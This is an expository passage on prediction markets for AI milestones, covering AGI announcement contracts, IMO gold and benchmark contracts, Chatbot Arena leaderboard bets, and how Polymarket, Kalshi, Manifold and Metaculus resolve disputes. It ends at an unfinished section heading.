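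OpenAI could also build something that most people would call AGI but never announce it as AGI, because the term has gone out of fashion. Altman's proposal to move on to superintelligence suggests this might happen. Bets on "Yes" would then lose even though the technology had arrived.

Until April 2026, an announcement also affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main cloud provider. Under terms the two companies published on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore save money by declaring AGI, but only if the panel agreed, and a public rejection would have been embarrassing.

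Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, traced what happened to the clause. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. On 27 April, they announced new terms. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* explains that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, which seems right, at least for the payments.

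It is hard to say whether this change should have raised or lowered the price of contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI. OpenAI lost a financial reason to declare AGI, but it also no longer faced the prospect of a panel contradicting it. Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2027 stood at 15% on 3 April, before the change, and Polymarket's stood at 14% in mid-May, after it. The comparison is rough because the exchanges differ, but it shows no sign of a large reaction. In principle, though, renegotiating a revenue share can change the odds that such a contract resolves "yes", even if OpenAI's models stay the same.

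### One price, opposite beliefs

A simple formula separates the technology from the announcement:

price = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the chance that AGI exists by the deadline, a is the chance that the company then announces it, and f is the chance that the company announces AGI without having it. For a contract on OpenAI, c covers only OpenAI's systems, and only announcements that the exchange would accept count towards a and f.

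Suppose a trader, Ann, thinks OpenAI has a 30% chance of building AGI before the deadline but probably wouldn't announce it. She sets a at 0.30 and f at 0.05, which makes the contract worth 0.09 + 0.035, or 12.5 cents. Another trader, Ben, gives AGI a 5% chance. He is confident that OpenAI would announce it (a = 0.90) and thinks the company might also claim AGI prematurely (f = 0.085), which makes the contract worth 0.045 + 0.081, or about 12.6 cents. Ann thinks AGI is six times as likely as Ben does, but they value the contract almost equally, so they have almost no reason to trade with each other.

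To get from the price back to the technology, a reader has to rearrange the formula:

c = (price − f) / (a − f)

The price alone doesn't determine a or f. If OpenAI would never make a false claim, f is zero and c is the price divided by a, so the chance of AGI is at least as high as the price. If OpenAI would certainly announce a real AGI, a is 1 and the chance of AGI is at most the price. Without either assumption, a reader can't treat 12.5% as a lower or upper bound on the chance of AGI. If OpenAI would be equally likely to announce AGI whether or not it had it, a equals f and the price contains no information about the chance of AGI.

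The formula also shows how far technical news should move the price. If a breakthrough raises both traders' estimates of c by ten percentage points, the contract's value rises by a tenth of a − f, which is 2.5 cents for Ann and about 8 cents for Ben. If the price hardly moves after an impressive model release, traders may have been unimpressed, or they may have been very impressed but doubt that OpenAI will use the word.

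Ann and Ben would still disagree widely about whether OpenAI has AGI after the contract resolves. If OpenAI makes an announcement and "Yes" pays out, Ann gives a 72% chance that the AGI is real (0.09 / 0.125), while Ben gives 36%. If the deadline passes without an announcement, Ann still thinks there is a 24% chance that OpenAI has AGI, while Ben thinks the chance is below 1%.

All this assumes that "AGI exists" is either true or false. Huang thinks c is already 1 by the billion-dollar-company definition. Halperin, talking about the same models but using the standard of a well-educated adult's versatility, told Roytburg in September 2026 that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

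### Prices that ought to agree

Two contracts on nearly the same event should have nearly the same price. In late 2025 they did, when The Information reported prices of 11% to 15% across Polymarket and Kalshi. But on 17 June 2026, price trackers showed about 13% on Polymarket and 5% on Kalshi for an OpenAI announcement before 2027.

At those prices a trader could in principle buy "No" on Polymarket for 87 cents and "Yes" on Kalshi for 5, and collect a dollar whichever way the contracts resolved, as long as they resolved the same way. That is a profit of 8 cents on 92, or about 7 cents after fees, in six and a half months. The danger is that Polymarket resolves "Yes" and Kalshi "No", in which case the trader loses everything. This could happen if newspapers agreed that OpenAI had declared AGI and OpenAI denied it, since Polymarket also uses a consensus of reporting and Kalshi does not. (The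 opposite mismatch would pay the trader twice.)

The difference in rules could explain the whole gap only if the mismatch had a chance of about 7%, which is more than half of Polymarket's 13%. Traders would have to believe that Kalshi would reject most of the announcements Polymarket would accept. That seems too much to attribute to one clause about reporting, so stale quotes and low trading volume probably account for a good part of the gap.

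Kalshi's any-company contract had a plainer inconsistency on 28 March 2026. PredictMarketCap showed a 51% chance of an announcement before 1 April 2028 and a 48% chance of one before 1 July 2028. Any announcement that meets the April deadline also meets the July one, so the July probability should not be lower. The two contracts have the same definitions and rules, so at least one of the displayed prices was wrong or out of date.

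The June prices for an announcement before 2027 also go out of date as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for an announcement. If the chance of an announcement were spread evenly over time, a contract worth 13 cents on 17 June would be worth only about 2 cents on 5 December, provided OpenAI had announced nothing in between.

### Defining AGI by tests

Metaculus avoids the question of what a company says about itself. One of its questions asks for the date of the first "weakly general AI system" and defines that milestone by four tests, which a single system has to pass:

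- a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, in which judges exchange text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which
- the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, at the 75th percentile of human students and working only from images of the pages
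- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the system learning to explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

Tests can go out of date, however, and the Loebner Prize, which has not run since 2019, is the clearest case. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, as "Ambiguous". The question on weakly general AI remained usable because it needs only a test of the same type, but someone has to decide what that type was. Metaculus administrators read transcripts of old contests, found that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and used this as evidence of how hard the test should be.

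Much depends on how hard the Turing test is meant to be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was the hardest of the four criteria because it alone is adversarial, with judges trying to expose the machine. By February 2026 it looked like one of the easier ones. The business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as reportedly met, in a post that Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises: the Turing test by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game remained. Either the LessWrong post misjudged the difficulty, or GPT-4.5 passed an easier test than the question intended. Mollick's tally also credits three different models, whereas the question requires one system to meet all four criteria.

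The last obstacle is an Atari game from 1984, which is a little odd. Part of the reason may be that AI companies have little to gain from running the test. The question includes the words "tested, and publicly announced", so a system that could pass all four tests does not count until someone shows that it can. The a in the formula therefore becomes the chance that someone runs the tests and publishes the results. The f becomes much smaller, because an unsupported claim would not satisfy the criteria.

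The question was still open on 26 July 2026, when Metaculus showed a median forecast of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The median had been 23 June 2028 on 20 June, so it moved more than nine months earlier in five weeks. For a harder question, which asks about the first general AI system without the word "weakly", the July median was 8 November 2030. Agreed tests make it clearer what forecasters have changed their minds about, but they do not make the forecast stable.

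Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts c directly. In an interview with Hannah Fry, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

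Legg's 50% forecast can be consistent with the lower odds on Kalshi, where an OpenAI announcement before 2028 stood at 26% on 3 April, as Solflare showed. Legg's forecast covers every developer and does not require an announcement. Suppose a trader accepts the 50% and thinks that, if anyone builds minimal AGI by then, there is an 80% chance that OpenAI will have done so too. That makes c 0.40. If the trader gives OpenAI a 50% chance of announcing AGI if it has built it, and a 10% chance of claiming it prematurely if it has not, the contract is worth 0.20 + 0.06, or 26 cents.

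## Olympiad medals, benchmarks and leaderboards as grounds for payout

Contracts on AGI are hard to interpret because the term has no agreed definition. Contracts on AI reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have also proved ambiguous, although a gold medal seems much easier to judge. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, who sit two sessions of four and a half hours with three problems in each. A perfect score is 42 points, and the organisers announce how many points earn gold. When AI systems reached the gold threshold, contracts with nearly identical titles pointed to opposite payouts.

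### What the AI systems achieved

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed "a gold medal score" in a statement reported by Courthouse News. OpenAI stayed out of the official process and had three former medallists mark each proof, settling on a score only when all three agreed.

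A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social network Xiaohongshu, announced full marks, which only seven of the 666 students achieved, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, and they had to submit their answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu described its score as the first perfect one by a large language model in the IMO's official evaluation process.

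None of these systems literally won a gold medal, because the medals go to students. The mathematician Emily Riehl called the 2025 medals "unofficial" in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Under a looser reading, a gold-level score is enough, but someone then has to decide who may mark the solutions and under what conditions. Dolinar vouched for Google's solutions, but Riehl also quotes him as saying that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

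*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces a post in which the mathematician Terence Tao explains why such details matter. Tao imagines a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a friendlier form, lets the team work together, or submits only the best of six attempts. Students who might not always reach bronze could then reliably reach gold. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. Mowshowitz accepted these objections but thought they mattered mostly for comparing models with each other, since almost no student would reach gold even with most of that help. That is a reasonable view of the technology, but it doesn't settle whether a result counts for a market's payout.

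### Contracts on a medal that depended on a prize

The title and summary of Kalshi's IMO market describe a gold medal, but the full terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, pay "Yes" if someone has won the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Grand Prize, which are separate competitions for AI developers. The Grand Challenge requires proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and developers must publish their system before the first day of the olympiad. The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AIMO Prize and reserves the grand prize for a publicly shared model.

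OpenAI and Google had used private models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI did not plan to release anything as strong for several months. Their results therefore won neither prize. Kalshi's contract should have paid "No" under its terms, even though the IMO's president had confirmed a gold-medal score.

Polymarket's 2025 contract had a similar flaw. According to its first sentence, the contract would resolve "Yes" if any AI got a gold medal at the IMO by 31 December 2025, but it named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its sources. The contract attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in trading. In the last recorded trades, "Yes" cost 0.1 cents, so these traders were evidently almost certain of "No", although the price doesn't establish how the contract was officially resolved.

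The difference in rules affected prices before the contest. In April 2025, "Yes" cost 30 cents on Kalshi. A trader on Manifold, which uses play money, noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30% and Manifold at about 70%. Another replied that the real-money contracts were probably about an open-source AI, which was close to the truth. Mowshowitz later wrote that prediction markets had priced gold as unlikely in 2025. In the real-money markets, at least, the low price partly reflected doubt about whether a prize would be won.

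Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 in November 2025, four months after the OpenAI and Google results, and kept the same wording and sources. Traders seem to have priced it as a question about mathematics. "Yes" cost 78 cents in April 2026, according to *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, and 82 cents in June. Then Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced their perfect scores. In August, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* displayed 15% in one place and 22% in another.

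Suppose g is the chance, as traders saw it in June, that an AI would reach gold level in July, and r is the chance that Polymarket would then pay "Yes". If "Yes" could not win in any other way, the contract was worth

g × r.

The perfect scores raised g to 1, so the August price estimates r alone, at roughly 0.15 to 0.22. If r was already that low in June, the contract was worth at most 22 cents then, however good AI was at mathematics, and buyers paid about four times too much. Otherwise, traders learned something over the summer about how the contract would resolve. Anyone who saw only the price would have concluded that AI did badly at the 2026 olympiad.

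The June price reflected very little money. Polymarket trading records show that the contract had drawn about $6,000 from 99 traders. In one week, a single account bought about 71 "No" shares at 18 cents each, for roughly $13, while other people bought "Yes" a few dollars at a time. If the contract pays "No" when it ends on 31 December 2026, that account will collect about $71.

### The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

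Manifold's largest IMO market, which did not depend on a prize, grew out of a public disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes their forecasts from early 2022. Christiano put the chance of gold at no more than 8%, and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%.

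Yudkowsky and Christiano planned to keep score in bits. Yudkowsky's probability of an AI winning gold was twice Christiano's, so a gold would earn him log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. One result could therefore provide only a little evidence about whose view of AI was better.

Yudkowsky first considered betting on the Grand Challenge, but noticed that it required developers to publish their system before the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop a claim from counting as true even when the technology existed, so he made his forecast about technical capability instead. Kalshi and Polymarket later did tie their contracts to the Grand Challenge.

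Manifold's market was to resolve "Yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky could therefore settle it as "Yes" alone, and an AI success would make him look better. One trader complained that the rule favoured "Yes". The market also left open whether the AI had to exist before the contest. Some months before the 2025 olympiad, a trader argued that a new OpenAI model could settle the matter by solving the 2024 problems, if it had never seen them. Another disagreed and bet 10,000 mana on "No". Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

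Metaculus, by contrast, apparently accepted a test on older problems when it resolved a similar question. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) concerns the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest in programming. Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025, months before that year's contest.

Christiano also published his conditions for conceding. He required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems for gold, within 4.5 hours for each day's set. Partial credit would not count, and a company could not make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best. If a company gave no running time and its system seemed to need a lot of computing power, he would assume the system had taken too long. Companies could mark their own proofs, as long as the marks looked defensible.

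OpenAI's announcement fits these conditions closely. It reported five complete solutions in two sessions of 4.5 hours, with no tools or internet, and came within days of the exam. The market's price jumped to 93%. Mowshowitz still didn't think the bet was clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had concerned the hardest problem, and neither company solved problem 6. That objection bears on who understood AI better, but the market was only about gold, and "Yes" was the right answer under Christiano's own conditions.

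### Other rules for the same olympiad

Other Manifold users wrote their own versions of the question. One, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, required reliable publications to report a gold-level score within a month of the contest. It allowed ordinary-language or formal proofs and unlimited computing power, but no internet access and no more time than the students had. The July announcements were enough for "Yes" under these rules. Traders had still argued about whether an AI could make many attempts at a problem. One replied that it could if a computer checked the proofs, but not if people had to read them.

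Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) resolved "No" on 29 July 2025. Its creator relied on MathArena, whose tests of public models on the problems found none close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper reported gold-level results from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled solutions 20 times. With the answers online, people could nudge a model towards them, even unintentionally, or in the extreme case paste in the solution and ask the model to repeat it.

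The creator offered to refund "Yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompting also reached gold or nearly gold in 2026. The offer was generous, but it shows how much the creator had to decide alone. The rules required credible evidence that outsiders had run the model and produced the solutions, but did not specify how much help they could give it. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance* was even looser because it accepted equivalent performance after the problems came out. The Gemini paper would have had a better claim to a "Yes" resolution under that wording.

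Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?* covered several olympiads and resolved its IMO answer "Yes". The creator was still clarifying the rules after the IMO results came out. Manifold records that on 21 July the creator decided an AI could direct a human assistant in contests with laboratory work. On 25 July the creator added conditions for what counted as gold. These clarifications may have been sensible, but people who had already traded could not have known about them when they did so.

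| Market on the 2025 olympiad | What "Yes" required | After the July 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Someone wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Grand Prize | "No" under the terms |
| Polymarket | An AI gets gold, with the same two competitions as sources | "Yes" last traded at 0.1 cents |
| Manifold, largest market | Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges success | "Yes" under Christiano's conditions |
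| Manifold, one-month limit | Reliable publications report a gold-level score in time | "Yes" under the rules |
| Manifold, public model | Outsiders can run the model and get gold-level solutions | Resolved "No" |
| Manifold, several olympiads | An AI gets gold, as the creator defines it | IMO answer resolved "Yes" |

Even when a market's question is perfectly worded, a medal is a rough measure of ability. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called medals "a fickle metric" because the threshold for gold depends on how well the students do. The difficulty of the problems also varies from year to year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a US coach's difficulty ratings, which put the five problems that AI systems solved that year between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. The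 year before, Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 but earned only silver.

Both companies scored exactly at the gold threshold in 2025, so both might have missed gold if the threshold had been one point higher or if one of the five easier problems had been much harder. Christiano had also anticipated that the result could depend on which problems the organisers chose. He thought a system good at a few standard types of problem could get gold in 10% to 20% of years. A trader in an IMO contract is therefore betting partly on AI and partly on a committee's choice of problems.

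### One model, two benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI, avoid some of these difficulties. Their pass marks do not depend on how a group of students scores, and anyone with access can rerun the tests. But the same model can get very different scores depending on the software that presents the tasks, keeps track of earlier steps and gives the model any tools.

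In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A contract on whether an AI would score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would resolve "Yes" under the first score and "No" under the second. The rules would have to name the setup, because both scores came from ARC Prize's test and naming ARC Prize as the source would not determine which one counts.

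A model may score differently in a standard setup than in an adapted one, and neither score is obviously the true one. The standard setup makes comparisons fairer because every model faces the same conditions. An adapted setup may better show what people can get the model to do, since companies build software around the models they sell. Traders can research either score, but they need to know in advance which one determines the payout.

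Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition* combined several such thresholds in one contract, which paid "Yes" only if none of its listed events happened in 2025. The list included GPT-5 scoring above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and any AI scoring at least 90% on FrontierMath or 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The rules shown on the site did not specify a test setup for any of these benchmarks and linked to fuller rules in two image files. A dispute about any one event could decide the whole contract, and traders had already found several ways to read another event on the list, "AI wins IMO gold medal."

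Contracts on the Millennium Prize problems could repeat the mistake made with the olympiad prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem but waits at least two years after publication before considering an award. If a contract on whether an AI would solve one of them by the end of the year used the institute's award as its source, it would pay "No" even if mathematicians accepted a proof within days. The rules would also have to state how much a mathematician could guide the AI before the solution no longer counted as the AI's own.

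### Leaderboard contracts

Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model attract much more trading. The June 2026 market, *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, drew 7,380 traders and about $5 million. The winner was the company whose model ranked first on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 30 June, with an option called style control switched off. If models tied on rank, the one with the higher Arena score won, counting any unrounded digits in the site's data. If the scores were also equal, the company whose name came first alphabetically won.

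Arena's users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B)/400)).

If A leads by 10 points, it wins about 51.4% of votes, so the whole $5 million can depend on a difference that few users would notice.

Style control adjusts the scores for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more correct. Suppose A beats B in 55% of votes, a lead of 35 points, but A's longer, neater answers would have won 57% of the votes, or 49 points, on style alone. With style control on, A trails B by 14 points. Either ranking could be right, depending on the purpose. Voters preferred A's answers, but a company choosing a model for research might care more about B's content. The contract specifies which ranking counts,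 but a headline about the "best AI model" leaves out this detail.

Polymarket's earlier contracts in the series used the Arena score as the first criterion, and later ones use rank. Under the June rules, this change makes almost no difference to the result. Arena has traditionally calculated a model's rank by counting how many other models are better by more than the margin of error, then adding one. No model can be better than the one with the highest score, so the highest scorer always ranks first, perhaps tied with others. Polymarket then breaks any tie by score, so the highest scorer wins. Kalshi's leaderboard contract does not count a tie for first place, so it may have no winner on a day when the top two models fall within the margin of error, even though Polymarket's method would produce one.

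The alphabetical rule matters only if two scores are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens with unrounded scores. If Polymarket used whole numbers, and the gap between the leading companies were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points, rounding would produce a tie about 2.5% of the time. Anthropic would then beat Google or OpenAI because its name comes first alphabetically, so its contract would be worth about 2.5 cents more than that of an otherwise equal company.

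The check time can matter more, because a company could lead for 29 days in June, fall behind on the morning of the 30th and lose. If the site were down at noon, the contract would resolve on the first check after the site came back, and a new model might have been released by then. Fixing the minute in advance at least prevents arguments about which day counts, and traders can take release schedules into account.

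*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena had let a few large companies test many unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, and the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that score would be about 10 points too high. More votes after publication should reduce this error, but a contract with a fixed check time may pay out before they do.

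### Five ways a specific question can fail

These cases involve four different faults, and Metaculus's question about the defunct Loebner Prize adds a fifth.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Kalshi's IMO contract depended on two separate prizes | Clear from the full terms, but contrary to the title |
| Dead source | Metaculus's question depended on a Loebner Prize medal | No one left to supply the answer |
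| Unstated conditions | Manifold's public-model market did not limit hints or repeated attempts | The creator had to choose a standard after seeing the results |
| Measurement variants | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% or 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 | Two official figures can support opposite rulings |
| Arbitrary tie-break | Polymarket can decide an exact tie by alphabetical order | Certain, but unrelated to which model is better |

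A contract that names the wrong source or breaks ties arbitrarily can resolve without dispute. Its price may forecast the payout very well but still mislead anyone who reads only the title. If the source is no longer available, conditions are left unstated, or several measurements are valid, careful readers can disagree about who should be paid.

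## Who decides the outcome and how disputes are settled

Careful readers can disagree about how a market should resolve, and platforms differ in who decides. On Kalshi the exchange itself decides, on Metaculus the site's staff, and on Manifold usually the person who posted the question. Polymarket leaves contested outcomes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, most of whom are anonymous. Anyone who buys its contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI is therefore betting partly on what OpenAI does and partly on how these token holders would interpret a few lines of rules.

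### How a dispute on Polymarket reaches a vote

Suppose Sam Altman says on a podcast in December 2026 that OpenAI has built AGI, but it is unclear whether he is serious. Before holders of "Yes" can collect, a proposer must submit "Yes" as the outcome and post the $750 bond, which the proposer loses if the proposal is wrong or too early. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals on individual contracts to a whitelist of proposers. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) gives the entry requirement as at least five proposals in the previous six months, 95% of them accurate.

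Holders of "No" have two hours to object by posting a bond of the same size. A first objection starts a second round, with a new proposal and another window for objections. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of code for Polymarket's newer contracts, explains that UMA's voters eventually rule on the first proposal, but the market is settled by the second round regardless of their ruling. If someone objects again in the second round, UMA's voters decide the outcome. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that a contract on whether wallets attributed to Bitcoin's inventor had moved any coins was at this stage in early December 2026, after traders challenged two proposals of "Yes".

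Before the vote, anyone can argue the case on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours. According to UMA's *Voting*, voters then have 24 hours to submit encrypted votes and another 24 to reveal them, so nobody can see which side is ahead before voting. Polymarket estimates that a disputed contract takes four to six days to resolve.

Votes count in proportion to the tokens each voter has staked (locked up in the voting system). Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters have to vote with at least 5 million tokens in total, and holders of 65% of all staked tokens have to agree. Otherwise the question moves to the next voting round. Anyone who votes for the losing side, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake, and the voters on the winning side share those tokens.

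The bonds give traders with large positions more incentive to dispute an outcome than traders with small ones. The winner of a vote gets the bond back plus half of the loser's, or $375. A trader whose 10,000 "Yes" tokens are about to become worthless gains on average by disputing if the chance of success is above about 7%. A trader with 100 tokens needs a chance of about 60%, and one with none needs about 67%. Plain errors should still attract objections, but an arguable outcome in a market as small as the 2026 AGI contract could stand because no trader has enough at stake to dispute it.

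### Why the voters may not be impartial

Voters earn money by agreeing with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing which face others will find prettiest. The system works when the facts are plain, because the truth is the easiest guess, but when the rules are vague, the safest guess may be whatever the largest token holders favour. Encryption hides the votes, but large holders can still state their views during the debate.

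A few holders have most of the votes. *SoK* found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass an outcome on their own. If those are shares of staked tokens, the top five could block any outcome but not pass one alone, since the other wallets would fall short of the 65% needed. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* cites a spring 2026 Bloomberg analysis that found nine wallets had cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket contracts over three years.

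Bloomberg also found that these nine had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position", as quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. They could be deciding the results, or most disputes could have an obvious answer that competent voters would agree on without coordinating. Their votes on questions that split informed people would help show which explanation is right.

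Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, reported that nothing stops token holders from voting on bets in which they have money. According to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, The Wall Street Journal's analysis of blockchain records traced at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had a direct stake in the result in about one dispute in five. These findings don't show that conflicted votes changed any of those results, because one small voter among many makes little difference.

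But the penalty for a losing vote is a weak deterrent. A voter with $1 million staked risks $1,000. If they also hold 50,000 "Yes" tokens, voting "Yes" against the evidence is profitable on average if it raises the chance of a "Yes" ruling by more than two percentage points. The main restraint on large holders is probably that visibly wrong rulings would reduce the value of their voting tokens. But *SoK* points out that a falling token price also makes it cheaper for someone else to buy enough votes for the next attack.

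A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them. The group UMA.rocks had removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This argument has some merit, since people who have studied a contract closely enough to judge it have often traded it. A court may consider the matter, because a lawsuit covered in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleges that the process is open to manipulation.

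Polymarket also influences rulings, although its terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes. After trading has begun, it can publish "Additional context" that voters are supposed to consider. Under its policy, these clarifications can't change the question's fundamental intent, but traders may disagree about what that intent was.

One disputed contract was on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, after the deadline, the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported that traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the contract as "No" and that "Yes" cost 12 cents, even though nobody denied the sale. DeFi Rate blamed a change in the rules for one trader's $500,000 loss. A contract on whether an AI will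 pass a test by 31 December could run into the same problem if a laboratory ran the test on 30 December and published the result in January.

### Judges on Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus

According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), Kalshi's staff check the sources named in the contract and refer ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee. Traders have to trust one company, but they know which one and can complain to its regulator, the CFTC. Kalshi collects fees whichever side wins, so it has less reason to prefer one outcome than a token holder with a position does.

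The creator of a Manifold question resolves it and may also have bet on it. Moderators can step in if the creator disappears or resolves the question in a way that plainly contradicts its rules. A question can also be resolved as "N/A", which cancels the trades. Bets are in play money, so there is less to gain from cheating. The main risk is that the creator has to invent a standard after seeing the result, as happened with hints and repeated attempts in the olympiad markets.

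Metaculus staff can declare a question ambiguous, as they did with the Loebner Prize, or annul it. Forecasters then receive no score. This is fair to them, but it leaves questions that turned out to be unanswerable out of the site's accuracy record. A good record is therefore little help in interpreting a forecast on a vague question.

### Cardi B and Iran

In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket had to decide whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on a porch with other celebrities, but it was unclear whether she was singing along. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reported that traders had wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market "Who will perform at the Big Game?" and more than $10 million on a similar Polymarket contract.

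Kalshi decided that her appearance was too ambiguous to call, so it settled the contract at the last price before it had paused trading. "Yes" holders received 26 cents and "No" holders 74. One "Yes" holder complained to the CFTC and asked for $3,700, which matches the shortfall on 5,000 contracts that paid 26 cents instead of a dollar. Polymarket's contract first resolved to "Yes", but someone disputed the result, and a final decision was due on 11 February. If the "Yes" stood, Polymarket would pay "Yes" holders a dollar for the same event.

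Settling at the last price looks neutral, since it adopts the traders' own estimate. It has an odd consequence if traders see it coming. If everyone knew that Kalshi would do this, any price would justify itself: a contract trading at 26 cents would pay 26, and one trading at 50 would pay 50. What keeps the price from drifting is the possibility of an outright ruling. Let s be the chance that Kalshi settles at the last price P, and v the chance that it would otherwise rule "Yes". Then

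P = s × P + (1 − s) × v,

which gives P = v whenever s is below 1. But the closer s is to 1, the less a trader earns by correcting a wrong price.

Contracts on the war with Iran raised similar questions with far more money at stake. By 8 April 2026 traders had bet more than $170 million on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported doubts about whether Polymarket could settle the bets cleanly. In June, traders in a $345 million contract on a peace deal disagreed about whether an interim agreement satisfied the word "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In a related contract on a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, traders argued about whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted. The traders mostly agreed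 on the facts but disagreed about which events the contracts' wording covered, as they would if a company announced something close to AGI.

### How often people dispute an outcome

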